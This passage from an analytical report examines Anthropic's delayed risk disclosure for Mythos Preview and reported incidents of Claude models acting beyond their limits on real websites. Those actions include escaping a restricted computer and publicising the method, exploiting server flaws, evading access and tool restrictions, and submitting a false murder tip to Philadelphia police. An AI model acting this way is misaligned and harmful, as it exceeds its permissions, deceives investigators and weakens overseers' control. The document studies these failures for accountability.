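Version 3.0 of the policy also required Anthropic to publish a discussion of a new model's risks when it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. If Anthropic determined that a model in internal use could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, it had to publish the discussion within 30 days of that determination. Anthropic published the discussion of Mythos Preview on 7 April, 42 days after staff began to use the model widely.

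A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, argues that this was probably too late. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other partners had access before the announcement, many of them for several weeks, and in the post's view this already counted as a public deployment. The post is less definite about the 30-day rule. The 30 days begin only when Anthropic "determines" that the rule covers a model, and the policy set no deadline for that decision. Anthropic had rated the risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models", which may or may not be a significant increase.

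No reply from Anthropic appears in the discussion under the post. One commenter defended the company, arguing that a public deployment naturally means one that the general public can use. Another objected that Anthropic too often implies a commitment and then retreats to a narrower reading of it. The system card gives some support to both sides. In it, Anthropic cites the duty that applies when it releases a more capable model, but explains in a footnote that it renamed a section because "the model has not been released".

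The policy had rules for internal use and for public deployment, but apparently none for a release to a few dozen outside organisations. This gap matters because a company that classifies its own release also decides whether a deadline applies. The delay was a few weeks at most, and the complainant doubted that the details mattered much for the gravest risks. Still, outsiders could not agree on whether Anthropic had missed the deadline, even though a deadline should be one of the easiest commitments for them to check.

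### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

The Mythos Preview system card describes a test in which a simulated user told an early version of the model to escape from a restricted computer and contact a researcher. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Six months later, Anthropic reported a wider set of unintended actions on other organisations' websites.

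Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) sorts the cases into four categories. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got round restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic attributed most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

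The best-documented case fits that explanation poorly, because no restriction blocked the model's action. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. One Philadelphia police page described an unsolved murder and included a form for tips. Claude filled it in, claiming to have seen someone in the area who matched the description, although the page did not describe a suspect. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. These instructions listed foreseen dangers and did not rule out submitting forms, so they failed to cover this case, just as a severity scale can lack a suitable tier for a new kind of failure.

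Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. The company had been searching its records for related problems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal tests to find models that had broken out of a test environment or exploited mistakes in its setup. A model with permission to browse the web might not set off such a monitor. News reports give the date Anthropic found the tip but not how it was found.

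The police had noticed nothing themselves. They say Anthropic told them on 7 October, nine days after it found the tip and more than eleven weeks after Claude sent it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October and says the company shared the finding once it had completed a technical review.

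Anthropic judged that all the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It considered them significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In assessing those earlier incidents, Anthropic had considered it important that the models kept to the exercise, did not coordinate with other agents and did not hide evidence. It treated the tip similarly, noting that Claude seemed to be producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone for a purpose, but it said this view could change.

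The police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. It had never reached a detective, and the police saw no sign of a breach, but they still called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes their reminder that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers". In another statement, the police objected that an AI system had presented invented information as if it came from a person who knew about a murder.

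Anthropic considered the harm that followed and what the model appeared to be trying to do, while the police considered what a false witness could do to an investigation. A detective who follows an invented lead wastes the same amount of time whatever the motive behind it. Anthropic was right that the tip did almost no harm, but the tip was harmless only because the website had marked it as spam, for reasons the police did not explain. That makes it a fairly small near miss. It would probably have met none of the triggers in California's law, which covers deception of a model's developer but not of the police. Gomez and colleagues' criteria would probably have led to "discard", because misleading one murder inquiry falls well short of Level 4 harm.

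Anthropic responded more strongly than its rating suggested. It cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring "reliably" caught such behaviour. It also moved some public tests offline or stopped running them, began to change its training, and built a tool that blocked every case in the report in staff trials. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, asked whether the tool would keep working, which those trials cannot show.

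Cutting off the internet, like OpenAI's stronger isolation of risky tests, does not depend on a list of failures. But a model that is never tested on real websites may first misbehave on one after release. The measure also did not apply to customers' use of Claude.

### Who decided and who could check

| Decision | How discretion was used | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launches the GPT-4o update | With less caution than some testers' concerns suggested | The model's behaviour, because anyone could try it |
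| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview | With more caution than its policy required | The model's abilities, but only for partners and invited testers |
| Anthropic rates the website cases | As less serious than the police thought | The Philadelphia tip, because the police had their own record of it |
| Anthropic cuts off internet access in its tests | With more caution than its rating suggested | Very little |

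The companies made these decisions about their own products, and not all of the decisions favoured their commercial interests. This counts against the simplest version of the economic argument, in which a company with discretion always gives in to temptation. But the economic models predict average behaviour, and four well-known decisions are too few to test that prediction.

The companies seem to have noticed a problem sooner when more outsiders could see it. Hundreds of millions of people could use the GPT-4o update, and OpenAI knew within days that something was wrong. The false tip left traces only in Anthropic's logs and among the spam on a police website, and nobody found it for ten weeks.

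Most of the evidence on all three cases comes from the companies, which chose what to investigate and what to publish. Some of it is frank. Willison (2025), a software developer who had found OpenAI's first explanation of the sycophancy problem "relatively thin", compared the second to a good report on a service outage. But Anthropic did not name the organisations in its October report, partly at their request, so outsiders cannot ask most of them whether they agree that the impact was minimal. According to Bot Mutiny, Conrad Stosz of Transluce, which tests AI systems independently, told TechCrunch that the voluntary disclosure was encouraging but underlined the need for credible third-party verification.
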